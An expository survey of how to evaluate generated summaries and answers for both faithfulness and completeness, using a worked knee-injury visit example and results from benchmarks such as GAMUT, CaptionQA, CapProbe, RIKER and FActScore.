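This effect can be large in hospital discharge summaries. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, split the doctors' summaries of 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 facts and found support in the earlier notes for only 18.8% of them. A perfect summariser of those notes would therefore miss more than four fifths of the reference. About 65% of the facts that two language models wrote from the same notes had support.

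The doctors weren't making things up. Chung and colleagues explain that MIMIC-III, the public database behind both studies, has intensive care notes and radiology and cardiology reports, but lacks notes from other wards and outpatient clinics. The doctors had those notes and had also talked to the patients and to their own colleagues. A discharge summary also records decisions about medication and follow-up that the doctor may make only while writing it.

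The 18.8% figure also depends on a strict definition of support. A fact counted as unsupported if any meaningful detail was missing from the notes, and when the notes were too long to check at once, a single portion had to support the whole fact. An earlier study of the same database looked only at medical terms and found about 60% of the reference's terms in the notes. It covered only the hospital course section, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but both are far from 100%.

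Shing and colleagues proposed a correction in 2021, which they called faithfulness-adjusted recall. Let S be the facts in the source, R the facts in the reference and Y the facts in the output. Ordinary recall is |R ∩ Y| / |R|. The adjusted version is

faithfulness-adjusted recall = |S ∩ R ∩ Y| / |S ∩ R|.

It removes from the reference everything the source doesn't contain, then measures how much of the remainder the output conveys. In the knee case, this reduces the denominator from eight to six.

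| Output | Ordinary recall | Adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5/8 | 5/6 |
| A plus a guess of "no known drug allergies" | 6/8 | 5/6 |
| B | 5/8 | 5/6 |
| C | 2/8 | 2/6 |
| Everything in the record, nothing else | 6/8 | 6/6 |

The guess about allergies raises ordinary recall but not the adjusted score. Output B still ties with A because the adjustment only removes credit for inventions that match the reference and doesn't penalise other inventions. Shing and colleagues penalise those with a corresponding precision measure, |S ∩ R ∩ Y| / |Y|, which gives A 5/6 and B 5/10. A loses a point for including the nine days, a supported fact that the clinician left out.

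The guess in the second row is realistic. When Shing and colleagues tested summarisers on the family history section, two of them most often hallucinated the phrase "no family history". That section was often blank in the notes, while the doctors had typically written some version of "non-contributory". In another case, every system missed the stable angina listed in the doctor's summary. The earlier notes never mentioned angina, so ordinary recall would have lowered the systems' scores for an omission they couldn't have avoided.

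The adjustment can raise recall scores substantially. Based on the counts that Dua and colleagues report, ordinary recall is about 8% for the general-purpose model Llama-3.3-70B, and adjusted recall is about 33%. For Med42, a medical model, recall rises from 10% to 43%. The adjusted scores still show a serious problem, since both models left out more than half of the facts they could have found. Ordinary recall obscures this problem because it also counts thousands of facts that were never available.

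The measures developers commonly use for such summaries seem to track agreement on unsupported facts more closely than agreement on supported ones. For summaries by Llama-3.3-70B, Dua and colleagues found that the word-overlap score ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.49 with agreement on unsupported facts and 0.10 with agreement on supported ones. The gap was smaller for Med42, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.21.

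Adjusted recall is only as accurate as the method for deciding which facts match. Shing and colleagues used a program to extract medical terms, then compared the sets of terms. This is quick, but a set of terms doesn't preserve negation, so a note that the knee is not swollen could match a record that it is.

### Filtering or rewriting the references

Contaminated references do more damage when developers train on them, because the model learns to write things that its input doesn't contain. One remedy is to discard the worst references. This does little harm in large news collections, where one filter kept between 66% and 99% of the training examples. Hospital references are contaminated so often that a filter has to remove much more.

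Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, tried rewriting unsupported reference sentences instead. They worked with about a million sentences from doctors' accounts of hospital stays and classed 59% as unsupported, either because they contained a medical term missing from the notes or because their meaning was too far from that of the notes. To train a repair model, they had another model corrupt supported sentences by swapping medical terms and deleting words, and the repair model learned to restore the originals from the relevant notes. They then ran it on the unsupported sentences. One of these described a coughing patient who received Robitussin with codeine, but the notes mentioned only the cough and neither drug. The repaired sentence kept the cough and added that the patient was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support that did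 appear in the notes.

Finally, they trained the same summariser on each version of the references. The hallucination rate is the share of medical terms in the summariser's output that don't appear in the notes.

| Training references | Hallucination rate | Adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Only admissions that had an admission note | 20.1% | 41.2% |
| Only references with little unsupported content | 18.4% | 46.9% |
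| Unsupported sentences replaced by sentences from the notes | 5.4% | 52.4% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten, close to the notes | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten more freely | 5.6% | 57.1% |

Filtering the training data cut hallucination by about half but lost some coverage. Rewriting the data, which keeps every example and replaces unusable material with facts the summariser could have found, improved both faithfulness and coverage. Improving faithfulness did not require reducing completeness here, since a large part of the problem was in the training data.

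Some of the evidence is weak, though. The matching program that helped to select sentences for rewriting also calculated the hallucination rate, which may make the method look better than it is. In the human check, one clinician rated three summaries for each of ten patients. On a five-point scale, the clinician rated consistency with the notes at 1.5 for the original training data, 3.2 after filtering and 3.5 after rewriting, but coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7 with rewriting.

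These results are also dated, because the summarisers were small models that developers have long since replaced. Later work confirms the problem but doesn't repeat the comparison. In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) found that fine-tuned versions of the newer models Mistral and Zephyr still invented many medical terms and covered fewer of the important ones. Making the model list the terms it would use before writing each sentence improved both faithfulness and coverage. Dua and colleagues measured contamination with larger models in 2026, but they didn't train any models on filtered or rewritten references, so how much rewriting would help a current model is still unknown.

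### Questions with no complete list

The knee summary is based on a fixed record, but many chatbot questions have no such record, and for some no complete list of answers can exist. If someone asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, two answers that name entirely different dishes can be equally good. Both would lose points on a checklist that required seven particular dishes.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMUT, a benchmark built at Meta AI to deal with this. It has 1,813 questions, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it, about photographs mostly taken with smart glasses. For each question, the team first describes the structure of a good answer. Some facts stand alone, some belong to a list in which every entry is necessary, and some are steps in a process whose order matters. When many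 different items would be valid, GAMUT uses a "flexible list", which requires enough valid options but no particular one. Flexible lists appear in 86% of the questions.

Fixed rules then turn this description into yes-or-no checks, because model graders are more reliable on simple checks. For example, a flexible list of seven dishes becomes one essential check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven less important checks, one for each dish. Naming two dishes satisfies the essential check, and naming more earns extra credit. Naming a dish outside the seven doesn't affect the score.

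The grader decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If the numbers of checks in these groups are m, p, o and c, the score is

(m + 0.5p − 2c) / (m + p + o + 2c).

GAMUT calculates this separately for essential, valuable and background checks, and weights the results 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the eight questions that the visit record answers are treated as equally important, the formula gives output A 6/8, or 0.75. Output B meets the same six checks but contradicts two, so it gets (6 − 4)/(6 + 4), or 0.2. The penalty for contradiction separates the two summaries, which tied on adjusted recall. It doesn't penalize the invented allergy or blood pressure, because no check covers them. Similarly, an answer about food could include an eighth dish that doesn't exist without losing points. A benchmark of this kind still needs a separate way to verify claims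 that its checks don't cover.

The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%, so omission was much more common than contradiction. The penalty probably also affected the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro (53.1% against 51.8%), although it fully met only 45% of the checks and Gemini 2.5 Pro fully met 52%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer than half as many checks and did better on the essential ones.

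Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed GAMUT's questions, searched the web for evidence and wrote the initial rubrics from both. A small in-house team then revised the rubrics over two rounds. The team also tried other graders and found that Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking as Gemini, so Gemini doesn't seem to favour its own answers when grading. But all the graders used the same rubrics. If Gemini's drafts tended to include facts that Gemini would also mention in its answers, those answers would have an advantage with any grader. Measuring that advantage would require rubrics drafted without Gemini.

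## Grading coverage without crediting invented answers

After listing the items, an evaluator must define what counts as conveying one in an output. The most lenient test accepts any mention of the topic. Stricter tests require an answer to the question, an answer that matches a key, or an answer that the source supports.

Suppose the clinician in the knee case writes an answer key for all ten questions and remembers that the patient has no drug allergies, a fact missing from the record. Four possible sentences show how the tests differ.

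| Sentence in a summary | Mentions the topic | Answers the question | Matches the clinician's key | Has support in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician checked the knee for swelling. | Yes | No | No | No answer to support |
| The knee is not swollen. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The patient has no known drug allergies. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The knee is swollen. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

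Grading against this key, like grading against the clinician's reference summary, gives credit for the statement about allergies even though the record doesn't support it. Using a key can also cause a good answer to be marked wrong. If the key has "paracetamol" and a summary has "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug, a program that compares words will find no match, but a grader who reads the record can accept the answer.

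### Mentioning a topic and stating a fact

*A Workbench for Autograding Retrieve/Generate Systems* (Dietz, 2024) provides prompts for several of these tests. In one, a model rates from 0 to 5 how well a passage covers a key fact, or nugget. A passage gets 0 only if it doesn't mention the fact at all, and the description of a 1 includes the words "largely inaccurate". An evaluator who counts every rating above 0 as coverage could therefore credit output B for its false statement about the swelling. The nuggets are also limited to four words, such as "Early 1950s innovation" for a query about when rock and roll began. At that length, a nugget can easily name a topic without stating a fact about it.

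Longer nuggets leave less room for this. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, which the researchers used in a shared evaluation where dozens of teams answered the same search queries. For each query, GPT-4o read the relevant documents and compiled up to 30 nuggets, which were statements of at most 12 words, such as "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms". A model then labelled each nugget as "support", "partial support" or "not support" for each answer. Despite their names, these labels describe only whether the nugget appears in the answer. The researchers did not assess whether the cited documents back the answer, because they wanted to measure recall alone. Since the nuggets come from retrieved documents, an invented fact earns credit only if it happens to match a nugget, but as with any recall score, inventions do not lower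 the result.

### Rating an answer and checking it

The EXAM metric, with its hidden exam questions, comes with two kinds of grader. *An Exam-based Evaluation Approach Beyond Traditional Relevance Judgments* uses the small language model FLAN-T5-large for both. Each response is a set of passages, and the score is

EXAM Cover = (questions that at least one passage answers correctly) / (all questions).

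The two graders differ in what "correctly" means. In the self-rating version, the model reads a question and a passage and rates from 0 to 5 whether the passage can answer the question. A 5 means the answer is "highly relevant, complete, and accurate", but the model can check accuracy only against its own memory. Any rating above a chosen threshold, such as 1 or 4, counts as correct. In the other version, the model answers the question from the passage, and a program compares that answer with a key. The same formula therefore measures answerability when the model rates the passage, and coverage against a key when the program checks the answer.

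Two questions on a passage about skin both got a 4 under self-rating. One asked for the outer layer of the skin, and FLAN-T5's answer, "epidermis", matched the key. The other asked how the three layers of the skin work together to provide protection, sensation and regulation. It had no key, so the researchers could only highlight the relevant words by hand. The ratings don't distinguish the verified answer from the unverified one.

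The rating scale is also coarser than it looks. In one comparison with human judgments, the highest rating on any question was 4 for 3,448 of 6,352 passages and 5 for only 96. The program recorded a 1 if the model's reply contained neither a number nor an admission that the question was unanswerable, so a garbled reply counts as an answer when the threshold is 1.

The researchers tested both graders by ranking search systems and comparing the result with an official ranking. The rank correlation was 0.94 with a key and 0.87 with generated questions and self-ratings, so for these systems, grading without a key seems to reduce agreement only slightly. The systems retrieved existing passages and could not make up answers, so the comparison doesn't show how self-rating would rank systems that write their own text, although the metric is meant for those too.

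Checking answers against a key can also credit wrong ones. The EXAM program ignores capital letters, common words and word endings, then accepts an answer if the number of changed characters is less than 20% of the length of the longer text. The researchers checked by hand that this worked for their questions, many of which had a short name or term as the answer. The same rule would be dangerous for doses, because it would accept "250 milligrams" when the correct answer is "150 milligrams", which differs by only one character.

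In the knee case, an answer key taken from the record covers eight questions. Outputs A and B both score 6/8, since A omits the swelling and the X-ray and B gets them wrong. B's invented answers no longer raise its score, but it still scores the same as if it had left them out.

B was also unlucky. Suppose a system guesses the answers to those two questions, and each guess has a chance q of being right. Its expected coverage is

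(6 + 2q)/8.

With q at 0.5 this is 7/8, and even with q at 0.1 it is slightly above A's 6/8. Over many records, a developer who keeps the higher-scoring version of a system will keep the one that guesses. Checking answers against the record instead of the key doesn't help, because the record supports a correct guess as fully as an answer the system read there. The grader can make things worse if it credits answers that the output never states.

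### Questions taken from the output

Some metrics generate their questions from the text under evaluation, which saves the work of preparing them. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used one such metric, LExT, to select explanations that models had written for their own answers. In research on such explanations, "faithfulness" means that an explanation reflects how the model arrived at its answer. For one of the three scores that LExT averages, the model writes five questions based on the explanation and then checks whether they can be answered from it.

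An invented detail scores well on this test because it supplies both a question and the answer. If a model justifies its conclusion with a made-up statistic, it can ask what the statistic was, and the explanation will contain the figure. With one question for each claim, the knee summaries would score 6/6 for A, 10/10 for B and 2/2 for C. These perfect scores would not reveal B's inventions or C's omissions. The test could only identify a text too vague to contain the answers to questions about itself.

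LExT's other two scores measure how the model behaves when someone changes the explanation or the input, so invented details alone won't produce a high average. Still, Dhaini and colleagues found that LExT and a second faithfulness metric disagreed on about half of the explanations. Some of that disagreement comes from their labelling only the top quarter of LExT scores as faithful, whatever the scores were. They also used the full LExT average, so the disagreement can't be attributed to the question-writing part.

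An evaluator can safely take questions from the output if only the source's answers count toward the score. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. A model writes questions from both the response and the source texts, discards irrelevant ones, and answers the rest separately from each text. The score is the fraction of source answers that the response covers. B would add a question about allergies to the list, but the record has no answer to it, so the score would not change.

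This method can still credit invented details in an answer. A source answer counts as covered if the response's answer implies it. "Fell from a bicycle while racing a friend" implies "fell from a bicycle", so the response gets full credit even though the record doesn't mention a race.

### How well automatic methods find missing facts

Dejl and colleagues compared this question-based method with two others. One splits all the texts into short statements and has a model judge whether each statement implies another. The number of judgments grows quickly with the number of statements. With r statements in the response and c in the source texts, it is 2rc + c(c − 1), or 3,450 for ten response statements and 50 source statements. The other method uses a single prompt that asks a model to read everything and list the facts the response covers and those it misses.

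To test the methods on responses with known gaps, the team used two collections of conflicting texts, in which a response might report one side of a conflict and leave out the other. They measured how often each method's scores agreed with what was known about the response. The single prompt did best, with a match rate of 0.85 when Llama 4 was the grader. The question-based method reached 0.81 with a much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and depended less on the choice of grader. Its average had a standard deviation of 0.009 across five models, compared with 0.044 for the single prompt. Comparing individual statements was the least reliable method, probably because each statement had lost its context.

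These rates may be optimistic for other uses. Omitting one side of a direct conflict is a large gap, while a missing follow-up appointment in a long medical note could be harder to notice. In one of the collections, three of every four background texts were false by design, so a complete response had to include false information. The methods treat the source texts as reliable, so an evaluator has to make sure that they are.

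The choice of method also changes the scores. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, both of the better methods ranked gpt-oss-120b the most comprehensive of five models, but it scored 0.71 with the question-based method and 0.83 with the single prompt. The question-based method probably divided the sources into more facts, so there were more for a response to miss. Coverage scores from different methods are therefore not comparable, even for the same responses.

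Automatic grading is generally more trustworthy for ranking systems than for judging one answer. Pradeep and colleagues found strong agreement between automatic and human scores averaged over many queries, but weaker agreement on individual queries. Their model graders also seemed less likely than human assessors to mark a nugget as present. The pattern is more extreme in the EXAM results with an answer key, where the system ranking was close to the official one but agreement with human judges on individual passages was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa was about 0.08). Some of that disagreement arises because a passage can be relevant without answering any of the exam questions. Someone who wants to know what a particular summary omits should have a person check the grader's list.

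### Credit for leaving a question open

One way to discourage guessing is to give some credit for leaving a question open. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, do this for image descriptions. Their benchmark has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. A text-only model, Qwen2.5 72B, reads a description without seeing the image and tries to answer. Except on yes/no questions, it can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption." With K ordinary options, the score for a question is

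- 1 for the correct option,
- 0 for a wrong option,
- 1/K + 0.05 for "cannot answer".

Consider a system that can't make out some detail in an image. If it leaves the detail out and the reader model admits the gap, the description earns 1/K + 0.05. If the system makes up a detail that has a chance p of leading the reader to the correct option, it earns p on average. Guessing therefore pays only when

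p > 1/K + 0.05.

The threshold is 0.30 with four options and about 0.38 with three. A blind guess is right with probability 1/K, so it always falls 0.05 short, but an informed guess can easily exceed the threshold. For example, a system that sees a blurred traffic sign may have a better than 30% chance of naming it correctly from its shape. On yes/no questions, the reader must choose an answer even when the description omits the detail. If it guesses evenly, an omitted detail scores 0.5 on average, and an invented detail raises the expected score when its chance of being right exceeds 0.5.

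Yang and colleagues also chose questions that were harder to guess. They had Qwen2.5 72B answer each question ten times without a description, reordering the options each time, and discarded questions on which it did noticeably better than chance. They also tested whether candidate reader models would report that an empty description contained no answer. Qwen2.5 72B scored 92.61% on this check, so it occasionally answers without evidence, and a description can gain or lose points for something it doesn't contain.

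Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, handle silence differently. Their benchmark has 25,650 questions about regions of 346 images, each with four ordinary options and a fifth, "Not mentioned / Cannot be determined". They report two accuracy figures. Overall accuracy counts the fifth option as wrong. Effective accuracy leaves those questions out and measures how often the remaining answers are correct. Their "coverage" is the share of questions with a definite answer, right or wrong, which makes it a form of answerability. The three figures are related by

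overall accuracy = effective accuracy × answerability.

The table applies these rules to the eight knee questions that the record answers, assuming each question has four options and the reader admits every gap.

| | CapProbe overall accuracy | CaptionQA score | CapProbe effective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6.6/8 = 0.825 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Output B | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
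| Output C | 2/8 = 0.25 | 3.8/8 = 0.475 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Blank page | 0 | 2.4/8 = 0.30 | No score |
| A guess pays if its chance of being right exceeds | 0 | 0.30 | The current effective accuracy |

The last entry follows from the definition. If c of n definite answers are correct, one more guess with probability p of being correct changes the expected accuracy from c/n to (c + p)/(n + 1), which is higher only if p is greater than c/n. A system with an effective accuracy of 93% would need to be more than 93% sure of a guess to improve its score. The measure strongly discourages invention, but it gives C the same perfect score as A.

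CaptionQA's single score puts the three summaries in a sensible order, but it gives a blank page 0.30. Raising the credit for leaving questions open would deter more guesses and would also raise the blank page's score. In the published results, descriptions written to a prompt for a "very short caption" still scored between 47 and 61 out of 100, partly because they received credit for questions they left open. Moving from short descriptions averaging 21 words to ordinary detailed ones averaging 317 raised scores by about 34 points. Increasing the length further to 471 words added only 0.35 points.

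Another CaptionQA result shows why mentioning a topic is a poor test of coverage. Most scores were lower when the prompt listed the categories of information to cover than when it simply asked for a long description. GPT-5's score dropped from 89.8 to 83.2. The models tended to write a brief, formulaic phrase for each category, without the details needed to answer the questions. A grader looking for mentions of the categories would probably have rewarded these descriptions.

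In CapProbe, the 13 models differed mostly in how much they left out. Effective accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 94.5%, while answerability ranged from 36.4% for GPT-4o to 73.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o had the best effective accuracy but the worst overall accuracy. Gemini's descriptions led to wrong answers on about 5% of all questions and GPT-4o's on about 2%. This difference is hard to see in effective accuracy because Gemini's descriptions also led to many more correct answers. Huang and colleagues warn that the two accuracy figures only approximate the distinction between invention and omission, since the reader can misunderstand a description or be too cautious. Gemini also annotated the image regions and helped write the questions, which may have favoured its own descriptions.

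### Questions the source cannot answer

None of the scores in the table reflect B's penicillin allergy or blood pressure reading, because a key taken from the record has no entry for either. An evaluator can put those two questions back and count any definite answer as an invention. A summary can still say that the record doesn't mention allergies without being penalized. A then has keyed coverage of 6/8 and an invention rate of 0/2, B has 6/8 and 2/2, and C has 2/8 and 0/2, so the two measures together separate all three summaries.

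The test works only if the source lacks the answer, which is difficult to confirm in a large collection of real documents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) solves this by creating the facts first. Its benchmark, RIKER, fills a database with invented leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, then uses templates to turn the entries into documents. Some questions are about people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents. Others are about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause. The correct reply is "unknown" or "not applicable", which a program can score without a model judge.

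The table shows how often a model invented an answer to these questions, for collections of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The last column shows how often the model correctly answered questions about facts in a single document of the 128,000-token collection.

| Model | Invented, 32K | Invented, 128K | Invented, 200K | Real facts found, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 7.9% | – | 94.8% |
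| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 94.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% | 91.4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.4% | 40.0% | 36.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.5% | 32.9% | – | 7.8% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 93.2% | 96.3% | – | 32.1% |

Llama-3.2-1B invented answers less often than Mistral-Large-3 at 128K, but it could hardly find anything. A model that answered "unknown" to everything would have an invention rate of zero, so the rate should be reported with a coverage score. The 32K figures are rough because only about a tenth of the 110 questions in that set were unanswerable. Roig thinks the small sample probably explains the odd result for Qwen3-Next-80B.

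A follow-up tested ten models on four sets of questions, each with 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable ones. Across the ten models, the correlation between the rate of finding facts and the rate of inventing them is about −0.93, since the models that found the fewest facts also invented the most. Roig's conclusion that the ability to find facts does not predict resistance to inventing them is therefore too strong. Still, one rate can't replace the other, particularly among good models. DeepSeek-V3.1 found slightly more real facts than GLM-4.6 (95.1% against 93.8%) but invented answers nearly twice as often (17.3% against 9.7%).

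RIKER's rates don't carry over directly to summaries, because a question about a nonexistent tenant invites an answer in a way that a request to summarise a lease does not. Evaluators of summaries also have to keep the unanswerable items secret, since a leaked list would reveal which items a system should leave out.

### Verdicts for each part of a question

Users often ask several things at once when the source covers only some of them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026) is a small study of this situation. It has 30 cases, each with a three-part question and reference material that covers one, two or all of the parts. The material often includes details that invite an unsupported conclusion. In one case, it mentions that visa holders pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to healthcare as the main holder, but it doesn't explain what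 the surcharge covers. A model could infer, without support, that healthcare is free for the whole family once the surcharge is paid. A model judge gives each part one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Does the material cover the part? | What the response does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Answers from the material alone |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | Answers, but adds an unsupported claim |
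| Unnecessary withholding | Yes | Gives no answer |
| Correct withholding | No | Makes no claim |
| Unsupported claim | No | Makes a claim anyway |
| Refusal | Yes or no | Declines on safety or policy grounds |

A hedged claim still counts as a claim, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on your income." Under these rules, output A in the knee case has six correct answers, two unnecessary withholdings and two correct withholdings. Output B has six correct answers and two unsupported claims. B's other two answers contradict the record, and the scheme has no verdict for that, so an evaluator who adopts it should add one.

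Without instructions to keep to the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to answer only from the material and point out anything it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. With this instruction, Llama withheld 7% of the answers it could have given. An evaluation should therefore report whether the prompt contained such an instruction, since it can affect the results far more than the choice of model.

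Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. In one, a model was given a statement that many job sites prohibit bots and concluded that bots were not allowed. In another, "Most programmes require 6.5" became a requirement of 6.5. An answer key that contains only "6.5" would accept the second answer, and a check for whether the question is answerable would accept both.

These overstatements are also hard to grade. When Mohammadi labelled 30 parts by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, the two agreed on 20, and most disagreements were about whether an answer contained an added claim. Replacing the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the measured rate of added claims under the stricter prompt from 2% to 17% for Haiku's answers and from 8% to 19% for Llama's. Haiku's lead over Llama under the original prompt also disappeared, with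 the share of parts judged to be handled correctly falling from 54% to 30% for Haiku and from 44% to 32% for Llama. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 30 cases and one human labeller, who also wrote the rules, but the change of judge is still a good reason to repeat any close comparison with a second judge.

The study also tried RAGAS, a widely used automatic measure of the share of statements that the source supports. RAGAS gave less than full marks to each of 20 responses, including five in which Mohammadi had found nothing unsupported. It had counted sentences such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the reference material doesn't contain them. An evaluator who wants systems to say when they lack information should remove such sentences before calculating faithfulness, or the systems will lose points for doing so.

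## Checking claims for support, and why that check alone favours short outputs

Prepared questions catch inventions only on the subjects they ask about, but a support check starts from the output and covers every claim. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the output into claims.
2. Reword each claim so that a reader can understand it alone.
3. Find the parts of the source that bear on it.
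4. Label it supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

Suppose output B contains the sentence "It isn't swollen, and the X-ray took place today." The first step splits this sentence into two claims, and the second replaces "it" with "the patient's right knee". The record contradicts both claims. Applying the same steps to all of B gives its faithfulness score, which is the share of its claims that the record supports, in this case 6/10.

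The best-known version of this procedure is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed for biographies written by language models. For one response, the score is

(facts that the knowledge source supports) / (all facts in the response),

and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, and the scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for the search-based Perplexity. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which is why the team scored facts instead of sentences. Those models are long out of date, but evaluators still use the method. The formula gives every fact the same weight and ignores prompts that the model declines to answer.

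### How each step can distort the share

There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It contains two claims, but it could be split further, down to "California exists". Each extra claim adds to the denominator, so two programs can compute different shares of supported claims for the same text. An evaluator can spot this by comparing how many claims each program extracts. *ElementCheck* (2026) lists excessive splitting and drift in meaning as common faults.

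A model that splits a text into claims may also correct errors in the text. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) changed a year in the biographies of 176 well-known people and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, split them into claims. When the instructions told the model to fix any errors it found, 4.3% of the claims contradicted the altered biography. Under other instructions the figure was 0.2% to 0.5%, and many of those claims were not real corrections; some were fragments, such as "Louis, Missouri, was an influential poet". If the splitter corrects a false claim, the corrected version passes the check, and the output's error is counted as a supported claim. Yen did not measure how much this changes final scores.

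Comparing a sample of claims with the original sentences reveals both faults, which seem to be rare when the instructions are suitable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and another 13 made sense only in context.

Missing context can be hard to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith argues for government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is easy to understand alone, but a checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and mark the claim false. They therefore propose checking each claim twice, once as written and once with as much context as possible. The missing context matters if the verdict changes, and it can matter even if the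 verdict stays the same, because the checker may have found evidence about a different person with the same name.

That confusion can affect a whole paragraph. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a biography that combines two men called Dick Hanley, one involved in American football and the other a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the paragraph scores 100%, although the person it describes never existed. Someone has to read the paragraph as a whole to notice the error.

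The third step fails when the checker looks in the wrong place. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people with full internet access judge 786 facts from biographies. FActScore matched their majority verdict on only 70%, mainly because it consults a single Wikipedia page. The page on the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, does not name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the page on the film does. Agreement rose to 89% when a program searched the web for facts that Wikipedia had not supported. Web search is unsuitable for checking a summary of a visit record, because it would pass true claims that are not in the record. But a program can also miss the relevant page of a long record and label a claim "unverifiable" when a person could find it there, so claims with that label are a good place to start a manual check.

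Even with the right passage, the label may be debatable. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined 1,749 items from 14 collections used to test automatic checkers. They found the wrong label on 6.7% and called another 9.1% ambiguous. The true rates may be higher, because people reviewed only the 344 items for which a model had produced a good argument against the existing label. Some ambiguous items depended on background knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" means Manchester United, and others on whether a rounded number counts as correct. After the team fixed the labels and removed the ambiguous items, the specialised checker MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. A difference of a few points between two systems' support scores could easily come from the checker.

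### Raising the share by saying less

Even if all five steps work perfectly, Output C scores 2/2, which is as high as a summary that conveys everything in the record. Min and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their score, which measures only precision. A model can raise it by writing fewer facts or declining difficult prompts, so they recommended reporting the number of facts and the share of prompts declined. In their results, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37.

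The supported share also tends to fall when a model writes more. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and the share dropped from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. To see whether early mistakes caused later ones, they falsified the first sentence of each biography and let the model continue. The remaining sentences were about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%). They concluded that a model starts with the facts it recalls most reliably and then moves on to those it recalls less reliably.

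If the number of facts grows in proportion to the length, the 500-word biography has almost five times as many supported facts as the short one, and between eight and nine times as many unsupported ones. Some readers would accept that trade-off and others would not, but the share of facts that are supported is always higher for the short version.

Telling a model not to make things up can have a similar effect. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted made-up facts into condensed versions of Balzac's novels and asked four models about them. Some questions asked for a stated fact and some for an inference. Others tested whether the model would make up something the story didn't mention, and they call the success rate on these questions faithfulness. One prompt only asked for answers. A second also told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" where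 appropriate, and ended with "Don't make it up."

The table shows results for ChatGPT-5-mini. For the last two rows, the researchers scattered the facts around the middle of a text that filled the model's input limit.

| Text and prompt | Stated facts found | Inferences correct | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lengths, ordinary prompt | 96.4% | 95.8% | 74.1% |
| All lengths, "don't make it up" | 90.3% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
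| Full length, ordinary prompt | 89% | 88% | 73% |
| Full length, "don't make it up" | 72% | 68% | 90% |
| Facts around the middle, ordinary prompt | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Facts around the middle, "don't make it up" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Across all lengths, the instruction greatly increased faithfulness and only slightly reduced correct answers, so it did reduce invention. The perfect score in the last row means very little, because the model found none of the facts that were there. As with Roig's invention rate, a model that refused every question would also get a perfect score. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this effect "Faithfulness Masking".

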